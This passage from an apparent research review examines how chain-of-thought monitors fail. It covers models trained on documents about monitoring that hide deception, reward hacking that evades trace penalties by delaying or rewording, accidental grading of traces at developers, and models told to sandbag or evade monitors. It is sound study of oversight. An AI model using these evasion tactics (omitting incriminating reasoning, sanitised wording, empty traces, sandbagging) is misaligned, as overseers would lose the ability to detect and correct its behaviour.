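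Deception could also have moved to scenarios where it is harder to spot, but this would explain less than half of the 24-point rise in undetected deception. A run counts as deceptive only if the product has a defect. The 1.7% of all runs corresponds to 3.1% of runs with a defect, so even allowing for rounding, at most about 57% of runs had one. The behaviour-only copy already deceived in 46.4% of runs, which leaves at most 11 points for deception where that copy was honest. At least 13 points of the rise must therefore come from deception that the monitor would have caught in the behaviour-only copy.

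Undetected deception rose in all eight models. If the documents made no difference, the chance of eight results in the same direction would be less than 1%. That calculation treats the models as independent, but some belong to the same family and all were trained on similar documents.

When Anwar and colleagues rebuilt the monitor-aware version of gpt-oss-120b, their monitor missed 60.5% of the model's false denials, close to the 68% in the original study. The behaviour-only copy allows Haskins and colleagues to attribute most of their figure to the documents about monitoring.

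### Was the evidence still in the traces?

Haskins and colleagues had a language model judge whether each trace could plausibly have come from a scenario with no defect, to test whether the monitor had missed evidence or the traces no longer contained it. The model judged that 93.8% of the behaviour-only copy's traces could not have come from such a scenario, compared with 38.4% of the monitor-aware copy's. The monitor-aware copy often replaced reasoning about the defect with general reasoning about what to tell the customer. A better monitor might have caught some of its deception, but most of its traces no longer contained the specific fact that would have revealed it. The judging model could miss some of the same evidence as the monitor, but it would have to miss a lot to produce a gap of 55 points.

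The monitor-aware copy might have stopped using its trace and deceived customers without reasoning about it. Haskins and colleagues checked this by running both copies with reasoning turned off. The behaviour-only copy deceived in 10.5% of runs and the monitor-aware copy in 16.6%. If the monitor-aware copy had abandoned its trace, its rate of undetected deception with reasoning turned on should have been no higher than 16.6%, but it was 25.7%. The trace therefore seems to have helped the model deceive even when the trace didn't mention the defect. This is weaker evidence that the trace carried a hidden plan, because general deliberation about the customer could also help, and models trained to reason may behave differently when they can't.

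The effect was smaller on a harder, more agentic task, in which the model had to construct a full command for stealing login credentials. This is difficult without some reasoning in the trace. For gpt-oss-120b, detection fell by 7.4% on the turns in which the model carried out the theft. It fell by 22.5% on the other turns, because the monitor-aware copy stopped mentioning the theft when it didn't need to. Emmons and colleagues had also found that traces are more faithful when the reasoning is necessary. A developer would still lose some early warning, since the dropped mentions came from turns before the theft.

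### Evasion, avoidance or a rule of confidentiality

Although the two copies were trained on the same number of documents, the behaviour-only copy received extra documents about concealing defects, which may have led it to discuss defects more often in its traces. Part of the gap could then come from more open reasoning in the behaviour-only copy, rather than less open reasoning in the monitor-aware one. A third copy, trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject, would measure this effect.

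Haskins and colleagues raise another possibility, that the monitor-aware copy may have learned from the documents to avoid a topic without working out that mentioning it would lead to detection. A reader of their summary suggests a third explanation, based on a company protocol in the training documents against confirming internal information to outsiders. Once the model has learned that an outside monitor reads its trace, it may apply that protocol to the trace as well. It would then be applying an existing instruction broadly, which would not require a hidden goal.

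The reader proposes looking for the defect in the model's activations, to see whether it still affects the answer when the trace omits it. That would show whether the model still uses the information, but it would not separate deliberate evasion from confidentiality, because both involve knowing about the defect and leaving it out. Different training documents could do so:

- **A monitor that looks for something else.** The documents describe the same outside monitor, but say that it only checks arithmetic. A model trying to avoid detection has no reason to hide the defect from this monitor. A model following a confidentiality rule does, because an outsider still reads the trace.
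- **No monitor at all.** The documents discourage reasoning about defects for some unrelated reason, such as slow replies to customers. If the omissions are just as common, learned avoidance of the topic is enough to explain them.

The monitor misses the same deception under all three explanations, but they call for different remedies. Haskins and colleagues suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining data. This should help if omissions depend on knowing about the monitor, but not if the model can learn to avoid the topic from other text. They also caution that their documents expose a model to the idea of monitoring in a much more concentrated way than ordinary pretraining would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing about monitoring can cause obfuscation, but not of how much it has done so in existing models.

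### Does control over the trace make obfuscation easier?

The documents tended to reduce detection more in models with higher controllability. Haskins and colleagues measured controllability by testing how well each of the eight models followed ten instructions about its trace, such as reasoning in the third person. The correlation between controllability and the drop in detection was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 when they left out three instructions about individual characters, such as changes of case, and kept the seven that required restructuring the reasoning.

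The correlation of 0.80 comes from only eight models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.22 to 0.96. The models also differ in size and training, either of which could affect both controllability and obfuscation.

The persona experiment described earlier avoids some of this uncertainty by changing controllability directly. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, the experimenters gave the persona-trained gpt-oss-20b a side task to complete along with its main task, and measured monitorability as:

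score = share of completed side tasks flagged × share of runs without a side task left unflagged

A monitor that flags 80% of completed side tasks and leaves 95% of the other runs unflagged would score 0.76. With no instruction to hide anything, the average score was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the persona-trained one. When the experimenters told the models to hide the side task, the score fell to 0.22 for the persona-trained model but changed relatively little for the original. Selection is unlikely to explain much of the drop, since the two models completed similar shares of the side tasks, 35% and 32% on the mathematics set.

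This is evidence that control over the trace lowers monitorability. But the main comparison is with the original model, not with a copy trained on the same solutions in their ordinary wording, so the extra training on mathematics may explain part of the difference.

### Adding a penalty to the reward

Haskins and colleagues also tested what happens when a monitor penalises a model that knows about it. They trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on programming problems that it could pass by rewriting the tests. A trace monitor reduced the reward whenever it detected reasoning about rewriting the tests. Averaged over five random seeds, monitor-aware models learned to hack without detection about 40% faster than the controls, although the two groups had started at similar rates.

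Their summary presents results only for a penalty of 0.5. Because that penalty applied to both groups, the difference between them measures the effect of knowing about the monitor. Measuring the effect of the penalty would require runs without a penalty, to account for ordinary training drift.

A complete version would combine both factors in four groups. Suppose undetected hacking ended at these rates:

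| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Control documents | 20% | 35% |
| Documents about the monitor | 25% | 60% |

In this invented example, the documents alone add 5 percentage points, the penalty alone adds 15, and the two together add 40, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. A reader who saw only the penalty column would learn that the documents matter, but not that they matter mainly when there is a penalty.

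Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a trace monitor, then selected a version of the model that often hacked and concealed it. In that version, 86.3% of programs were hacks, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of them. This made the model useful for testing their repair method. But because they chose it for its concealment, those figures can't be used to estimate how often monitor pressure leads to concealment or how large the effect usually is.

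### When the monitor's score is no guide to behaviour

Zhou and Tao's programming experiment used two hidden tests per problem to check behaviour without relying on a monitor. A program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a hack, whatever its trace contained.

Before using any monitor in training, Zhou and Tao tested four monitors on 256 attempts from a run without a monitor. Half were hacks, and half had passed all the tests. They reported each monitor's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen passing attempt. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

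A language model that read the problem, visible test, trace and program had an AUROC of 0.505, which is about chance. It gave hacks an average suspicion score of 0.96 and passing attempts an average of 0.95. A threshold high enough to spare most honest work would have missed most hacks. No monitor had influenced these traces, but if developers had first tried this judge on a model trained against a monitor, they could easily have blamed its failure on obfuscation.

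Mislabeled attempts may explain some of the failure. The run ended with 98% hacks, and a hardcoded program can pass two hidden tests by luck, so some of the "passing" attempts may have been hacks too. That would push any monitor's AUROC towards 0.5. The labels were still informative, since the other three monitors scored 0.73 to 0.78 on the same attempts.

Zhou and Tao then used those three in training. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The other two measured how early the model had settled on its answer, by cutting the trace short, having the model answer from that point and checking whether it gave the same final program. One version used five cuts and the other a single cut a quarter of the way through. All three monitors had three training runs each:

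| Monitor in training | Hack rate at the end of each run | Median early-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1 |
| Probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | 1 in every run |
| Five cuts | 16%, 94%, 88% | 0 in every run |
| One cut | 93%, 13%, 9% | 0 in every run |

Runs with a median score of zero had hack rates from 9% to 94%. The averages were even more misleading. With the single cut, the run that hacked most (93%) had the lowest average score, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

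The form of the penalty made a score near zero easy to reach. Zhou and Tao compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

penalty = max(0, (attempt's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation)

An attempt loses reward only if it settles on its answer earlier than average for its group. If all eight attempts in a group settle late, none is penalised, so a model can avoid the penalty by delaying the hack instead of giving it up. In the three penalised runs with high hack rates, the model did delay its answer in the traces until after the point of measurement.

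The early-answer penalty clearly changed when traces settled on an answer, but it is uncertain whether it reduced hacking. In the table, all four runs with no monitor or the probe had a median of 1, and all six runs with the penalty had a median of 0. If the penalty made no difference, so clean a split would have a probability of about 0.5%. Hacking took over in all four runs without the penalty and in three of the six with it, but a difference at least that large would occur about 20% of the time by chance. Zhou and Tao didn't measure whether the penalty also reduced open admissions, so their result is evidence that the penalty altered traces, but it doesn't show how many more hacks a trace monitor would miss.

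### The probe as an accidental sham

The probe runs belong with the unmonitored run because the probe had no working signal during training. Zhou and Tao validated the probe by reading it at the end of the model's program, but in training they read it after an added question and answer about whether the response was truthful. Its score at that later position was about one billionth from the first recorded step onwards, so the training code subtracted almost nothing from the reward.

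This resembles a sham treatment in a medical trial, where patients go through the procedure without its active part. The probe runs ended with hack rates of 95% to 97%, close to the unmonitored run's 98%, so the monitoring machinery by itself seems to have had little effect. The comparison is useful because Zhou and Tao had only one unmonitored run and did not keep its training curve. But a score that is always near zero can't reproduce the side effects of a real penalty, such as making the reward noisier.

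Three seeds per monitor are enough to show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but not to rank the monitors. Zhou and Tao point out that even if all three runs with one monitor hacked and none with another did, the p-value would be 0.1. They also replaced one single-cut run after it collapsed into writing programs that passed no visible tests. If penalties sometimes cause such collapses, excluding the collapsed runs makes the penalties look more reliable than they are.

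### A monitor with random errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) include most of the missing controls, though their model, Qwen3-4B, wrote no reasoning traces. They trained it on programming problems where it could replace the tests with its own, and ran every condition with ten seeds. The model learned to hack in all ten runs without a monitor.

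Besides real monitors, they used simulated ones that knew whether each attempt was a hack but gave a wrong verdict at random, with an overall accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. Passing earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flag cost 3. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, for an average reward of 1.55 before penalties. If a is the monitor's accuracy:

expected reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3a

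expected reward for an honest attempt = 1.55 − 3(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking earns 0.8 points and honest work earns 1.25. With a 50% accurate monitor, hacking earns 2.0 and honest work earns 0.05, the same 1.95-point advantage for hacking as with no monitor. The 50% monitor therefore imposes full-sized penalties without favouring either behaviour, which makes it a better sham monitor than a probe stuck near zero.

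The more accurate simulated monitors help isolate evasion. Their mistakes are random, so the model can't make a flag less likely by changing its wording, whereas it can learn to exploit a real monitor's systematic mistakes. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. This suggests the real monitors failed partly because the model learned to exploit their errors, not only because they made too many.

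The unmonitored runs also let Wong and colleagues separate the judge's existing weaknesses from those the model learned to exploit. They looked for features of hacks that the judge, a language model, tended to miss. One appeared in 5% of hacks in the unmonitored runs and 29% in the monitored runs, as would be expected if training had favoured it. Another was more strongly associated with misses but no more common in the monitored runs, so the model had not learned to exploit that weakness further. Both associations were weak, so neither feature explains many of the judge's failures.

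### What a full experiment would need

No study described so far combines all these controls on a model that writes reasoning traces. A full experiment would have the following parts:

| Part | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| One shared checkpoint | Differences that existed before the training |
| An unmonitored arm | Ordinary training drift |
| A sham-monitor arm | Side effects of adding penalties to the reward |
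| Several penalty strengths | Results peculiar to one setting |
| Independent ground truth | Mistaking fewer flags for less misbehaviour |
| A monitor never used in training | Evasion that works against only one monitor |
| Enough seeds | Chance differences between runs |

The unmonitored arm should have no output monitor either, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against one can also affect traces. All arms should use the same problems, because a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of the monitor. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, hacking took over in only 60% of unmonitored runs instead of all of them.

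For the sham arm, researchers could run the real monitor and shuffle its penalties among the attempts at each problem. Suppose all eight attempts hack and earn 1 point, and the monitor deducts a point from the two that admit it. The average is then 0.75, so each admission has an advantage of −0.75 and each silent hack has +0.25. In the sham arm, the same two deductions fall on random attempts. The average reward and its spread are unchanged, but admissions and silent hacks have the same expected advantage. Any difference between the sham and unmonitored arms comes from the disturbance of adding penalties, and any further difference in the monitored arm comes from what the monitor penalizes.

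Penalty strength matters because it affects hacking and evasion differently. Wong and colleagues found that under weak penalties, the model kept hacking and incurred the penalty instead of learning to evade the monitor. An experiment with only a weak penalty might therefore make monitor pressure look harmless. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers. Researchers should report such runs instead of dropping them.

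Hidden tests could provide independent ground truth, preferably with more than two per problem so that fewer hacks pass by luck. They also let researchers compare the arms on each problem, as the selection problem requires.

A monitor never used in training can show whether the model has learned to evade only the monitor it trained against. If the training monitor misses many more hacks than it does in the unmonitored arm, but the unused monitor does not, the evidence is probably still in the traces. If both miss many more, the evidence may be gone, or the two monitors may share a weakness. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three unused judges fell by 30% to 34%. Rating whether the trace still contains the incriminating fact, as Haskins and colleagues did, would help distinguish these cases.

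Researchers also have to develop and test the unused monitor on separate runs. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated training with the same three seeds and the probe as a monitor, the model didn't start hacking or change its activations to evade the probe. With seven new seeds, its activations shifted substantially. Testing only on the original seeds would have made the probe look much harder to evade than it was.

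The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs, and extra attempts within a run can't make up for too few runs. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, hack rates across runs with the same early-answer penalty had a standard deviation of about 45 points. With this much variation, the usual formula gives around 50 runs per arm to detect a 25-point difference and around 13 to detect a 50-point difference. These figures are rough because most runs ended near one extreme or the other. If researchers only count how many runs end in widespread hacking, ten seeds per arm would distinguish ten out of ten from five out of ten (p ≈ 0.03), but not from six out of ten (p ≈ 0.09).

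An experiment with five arms (unmonitored, sham and three penalty strengths) and ten seeds per arm would need 50 training runs. Zhou and Tao's ten runs on an eight-billion-parameter model took about 200 GPU-hours, so 50 similar runs would take about 1,000. Many research groups could afford that, but larger models and longer training would need much more compute.

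## What can be learned from released models whose traces were graded by accident?

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces in some reinforcement-learning runs for released models, despite its policy against this. The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

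The accidental grading happened during full-scale commercial training, which few outside researchers could afford to reproduce. But nobody planned a control, so the value of the evidence depends on which comparisons OpenAI could make afterwards.

### How the grading came to light

OpenAI built an automated system to detect training on traces and used it to scan past runs. OpenAI found that some graders, the language models whose scores help set the reward, had received the model's trace as well as its output. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report, the affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5% of training attempts. Redwood was unsure whether this was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one portion.

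Neither OpenAI's summary of the incident nor Redwood Research's review specifies what the graders rewarded, which may matter more than the percentage of attempts affected. A grader checking a mathematical result might ignore a remark about hardcoding, while one scoring honesty or safety might deduct points for it. An honesty or safety grader could therefore put more pressure on traces at 1.5% of attempts than a math grader would at 15%.

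### Two comparisons behind the finding

OpenAI first tested whether seeing the trace changed the graders' scores. If a grader gives the same score with and without the trace, its reward can't favour leaving something out of the trace over admitting it. Language models don't score consistently, so some disagreement is normal. To measure how much, OpenAI compared two graders that saw no traces and had slightly different prompts. These two agreed about as often as a grader with the trace agreed with one without it.

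The test rules out a large effect of the trace on the scores. But Redwood Research points out that the two graders without access to traces might disagree 3% of the time, and the test would then miss a trace effect that changed 1% of scores. Redwood suggests averaging the scores over several prompts, with and without the trace, and dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the reward. This would directly estimate how much of the reward came from the trace.

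Even a 1% effect could involve a lot of training. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, which would give:

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

OpenAI treats the real amount as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research thinks that even this small fraction could exceed the amount of reinforcement learning used in almost all published studies of how quickly training damages traces. Its estimate assumes that a weak influence on many attempts changes a model about as much as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but says the developers of leading models probably know much more about it.

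The second comparison used OpenAI's monitorability score. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score.

The rerun produced something close to an unaffected version of GPT-5.4 Instant. GPT-5.4 Thinking has only a before-and-after comparison, in which a loss caused by grading could cancel out a gain from ordinary training. Redwood Research's review doesn't mention reruns for the other affected models. GPT-5.5 can't serve as an unaffected version of those models because it differs from them in many other ways and may have inherited some of the effects through training on text from earlier models.

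### How small an effect could such a comparison detect?

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 misbehaving runs from an affected model and 200 from its unaffected twin, and the monitor catches 80% in each group. The 95% margin on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.078

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so finding no difference would not rule out that the grading raised the miss rate from 20% to 28%, a 40% increase. If detection had fallen from 80% to 75%, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The fall would have to be about 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

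Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,300 misbehaving runs per model. If each model misbehaved in 1% of its runs, the evaluator would need more than 1.2 million runs from each. The margin also accounts only for the error from sampling runs of two finished models. A single rerun gives no estimate of how much two models would differ if OpenAI trained them identically.

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's score combines many tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the score, called g-mean², which multiplies the share of relevant behaviour that the monitor detects by the share of other runs that it leaves unflagged. In tests that add a cue, the model attempts each problem 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it. A problem counts only if the cue makes the behaviour more common.

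Chance can make a cue look effective when it isn't. In one test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to fall late in a reinforcement-learning run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. Many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the monitor had no sandbagging to find in them. Anyone who had graded traces during that run could have mistaken the drop for obfuscation.

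Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 attempts in each group to decide whether a problem counts, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A problem passes only if the cue's effect exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. If the behaviour never occurs without the cue, it must occur in at least four of the 18 attempts with it. A problem where the cue triggers the behaviour in 5% of attempts would pass only about 1% of the time. When fewer than 10% of problems pass, OpenAI doesn't report a score for the test.

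The stricter rule makes false alarms less likely, but it also means a steady score on these tests is mainly evidence about behaviour that cues trigger fairly often. The tests would be poorly suited to Redwood Research's hypothetical case, described earlier, in which grading suppresses power-seeking remarks that appear in 0.1% of the graded traces. Even without suppression, someone reading 1,000 such traces would have a 37% chance of finding no such remark, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

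OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one applied pressure to more samples than the accidents had affected in any released model, and the amounts tested did not change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident a trace sounds. But rare admissions might disappear with less grading, and Redwood Research would like to see experiments aimed at them. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident suppressed such concerning remarks.

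Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would have had about deploying the affected models. This estimate relies partly on trusting OpenAI, because some of the company's reassurances rest on evidence it hasn't shared. Redwood Research says the report would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

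In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to reasoning traces in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases that code included preference models, which score how desirable a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

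*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an August report in which Anthropic revised its estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed traces. The revised estimates were 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1% for Mythos Preview.

Comparing models with different amounts of exposure doesn't isolate its effect on how informative their traces are, because the most exposed model, Mythos Preview, was also much more capable than Opus 4.6. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without detection, Anthropic reported that success in runs with long traces had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. According to thezvi's paraphrase of the August report, Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability and that the SHADE-Arena results reflect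 this. That may be right, but a more capable model might have hidden the side task better even without the exposure. Separating the two explanations would require a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

A comparison within the model could provide weaker evidence. The exposure that Anthropic described in April occurred only in tasks using graphical computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and technical problems. A reader of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* wonders whether the model controls its traces better on software engineering than on those tasks. Researchers could compare it with an earlier, unexposed model:

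estimated effect = change on exposed kinds of task − change on other kinds of task

This would remove any improvement that affected all tasks equally. But it would underestimate the effect if habits learned on the exposed tasks had spread to the others, and it would be misleading if the newer model had improved more on some kinds of task for unrelated reasons.

A writer at Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that accidental grading of traces is the main cause. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer, so training on answers also shapes the trace. If so, most of the pressure on traces would remain even if none were graded by accident.

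### Why "no known pressure" is weaker than "no pressure"

A developer can train on traces despite having a policy against it. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's trace. Later incidents show why such statements need checking. In the August passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic admits that it found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

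Even well-informed outsiders can be wrong about whether a developer has graded its models' traces. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of grading pressure, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had graded some by accident.

The chance of finding an error depends on how much training it touched. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to Anthropic's reward code would probably have caught the 8% error, if the inspector knew to look for traces. With independent samples, the chance of seeing at least one exposed trace is:

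1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The same inspection would have a 78% chance of finding an error that affected 1.5% of episodes, but only an 18% chance of finding one that affected 0.2%. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic check, in which the developer changes the trace, leaves the rest of the attempt alone and tests whether the reward changes. This check can cover far more episodes than a person could read.

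For many open-weight models, outsiders don't even have a policy to go on. Their developers publish training recipes without stating whether any reward depended on the trace. Others state that one did:

| Model | Influence on traces described in its training recipe | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | A harmlessness reward model read both traces and answers | How much this changed the traces |
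| MiniMax-M1 | A reward model scored traces, and the model learned to exploit its preference for length | What else the reward model favoured |
| Qwen3 | Filters removed example traces that showed guesswork or contradicted the answer | Whether later preference training covered traces |
| Kimi K2 | Harsh penalties kept reasoning short | Whether the reward model saw traces |
| Llama Nemotron | The developers trained on long example traces | Whether the reward model saw traces during preference training |
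| GLM-4.5 | The developers trained three specialist models and combined them into one | What rewards shaped the traces of each specialist |

Only some of these influences are monitor pressure. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language, which probably makes the trace easier to monitor. The harmlessness reward is a clearer case of monitor pressure, because a trace that reveals harmful intentions could score worse than one that leaves them out. Qwen3's filters are harder to classify. If the model argues for option B in its trace but then chooses D because a professor suggested it, a filter for contradictions might remove that trace. The remaining examples could teach the model to construct an argument for D instead.

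Young's hint-test acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is a fair measure of the released model, but not of a model free from monitor pressure. Researchers can't correct for that pressure by assuming it always lowers the rate. A harmlessness reward might teach a model to hide a questionable motive, or to point out that using a leaked answer is wrong, which would raise its acknowledgement rate for that hint.

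Suppose an open-weight model would have acknowledged 80% of hints without any pressure on its trace, but an undisclosed reward reduced this to 60%. A researcher who assumes the released model was never under such pressure will attribute the entire 40% omission rate to baseline unfaithfulness, when half of it comes from pressure.

This problem affects a controlled experiment less, because both copies of the released model were exposed to the same earlier pressure and the difference between them still measures the new monitor's effect. But the result may not apply to a model trained with less of that pressure. The earlier reward could already have removed the admissions that were easiest to suppress, leaving fewer for the new monitor to remove.

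Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing their starting model carefully. Haskins and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in their experiments on documents about monitoring. If OpenAI's scan covered that model, it is a better starting point than DeepSeek-R1, because it is not on OpenAI's list of models with accidentally graded traces.

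## Can the cause be identified in a model whose training history is unknown?

An investigator who has only a finished model can't build a control arm, because that would mean repeating the developer's training without the monitor. The remaining evidence has to come from the model itself. It helps only if it is more likely under one cause than under the other:

odds of pressure after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | pressure) ÷ P(evidence | no pressure)

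Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that monitor pressure contributed to a model's omissions, then finds that the model has a trait shared by 60% of models trained under such pressure and 40% of other models. The odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that pressure contributed. An alarming trait would leave the odds unchanged if it were equally common in both groups. Too few models have known training histories to estimate such percentages, but the investigator can still ask whether baseline unfaithfulness and monitor pressure would plausibly produce the same evidence.

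### An unexplained loss in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a released model with this problem. Using the tests by Guan and colleagues, OpenAI found that a monitor reading only traces did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's traces were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length.

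It remained in two others. In one, the prompt for a health question included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's traces gave reasons that looked independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A penalty applied only to traces could produce this combination, but so could ordinary training that moved explanations from the trace to the answer.

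Astra's wording also changed. On coding tasks that it could pass only by breaking a constraint, its shorter traces often presented the workaround as normal restructuring of the code, whereas Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. A monitor that penalised words like "bypass" would favour the milder wording, but so might a reward for professional-sounding answers.

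### Control over the trace

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, the test that produced the March 2026 controllability scores mentioned earlier. It combines more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. Current leading models scored from 0.1% to 15.4%. The 36.1% that The Decoder reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above this range, possibly because that model was more than a year old and OpenAI no longer counted it as current.

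Models often kept breaking the instruction after detecting that they were breaking it. They controlled their final answers much better, scoring 37.8% to 69.3% according to The Decoder. The low scores for traces therefore don't reflect a general inability to follow such instructions.

Six months later, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%, while the older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own evaluation. Both sets of figures show a large increase, but they aren't directly comparable because longer traces are harder to control.

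Anwar and colleagues show how much length can matter. They ran part of CoT-Control on the GPT-OSS-120B model that they had trained to reason briefly. Its score rose from 3.17% to 9.05%, but its median trace also shrank from 681 tokens to 230. They adjusted for this with a formula based on earlier models, where L is the median length:

adjusted score = raw score × (681 ÷ L)^−0.368

For the shortened traces, this gives 9.05% × (681 ÷ 230)^−0.368, or 6.07%. Length therefore accounts for about half of the increase. Because the training involved no monitor, the other half suggests that ordinary training can increase controllability, though the adjustment is rough because the exponent is an average over other models.

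The score also combines forms of control that affect monitoring very differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra alternated uppercase and lowercase letters while working through a physics problem, and the calculation remained readable. In another, it had to identify a historical official while thinking about something else. It described a quiet room and then gave the right name, so a monitor would have learned nothing from the trace. This second question mainly required recall, so Astra could answer it without writing any reasoning.

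Astra had less success at hiding reasoning it needed. OpenAI asked it to work on a software task while secretly solving difficult mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could read everything always detected the extra work. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't disguise complex reasoning as unrelated text. High controllability is therefore mainly a concern for misbehaviour that takes little written reasoning, such as hardcoding a test result.

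High controllability makes concealment possible, but it doesn't establish that the model has concealed anything or why it gained the ability. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability score rose during reinforcement learning, unlike those of earlier models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that training involved no significant direct grading of traces, and it doubts that architectural changes caused the rise. A greater ability to solve problems without a trace accompanied the rise. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

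Even if OpenAI is right about direct grading, indirect pressure is still possible, since rewards for outputs can also affect traces. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, even though it has the training records and earlier versions of the model. An outsider with only the final score has much less evidence.

A low score wouldn't rule out pressure either. Training can make silent traces more common by rewarding them, even if the model can't leave something out on request. A model might therefore fail almost every CoT-Control instruction and still have learned never to mention hardcoding in its trace.

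### Telling the model about a monitor

A more direct approach is to tell the model that a monitor reads its trace, and then see what changes. In the March tests, this raised controllability, meaning how well models followed instructions about their traces, by at most four percentage points, according to The Decoder. The tests did not measure whether models stopped revealing misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested this second question on Astra with a cybersecurity exercise. Astra rarely attacked the decoy service on its own, so OpenAI told it to, then measured how many successful attacks a monitor could detect from the reasoning traces alone. The monitor caught all of them when Astra was told nothing about monitoring. When a message told Astra that the monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions, the detection rate fell substantially, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Astra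 wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had no trace at all. Explicitly telling Astra to hide the attack reduced detection further. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

A second test gave a different result. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Also telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made little difference to how often the monitor detected the underperformance, and OpenAI saw no hidden obfuscation. When the instructions told Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. This suggests that Astra could hide its underperformance, but that knowing about the monitor wasn't enough to make it do so.

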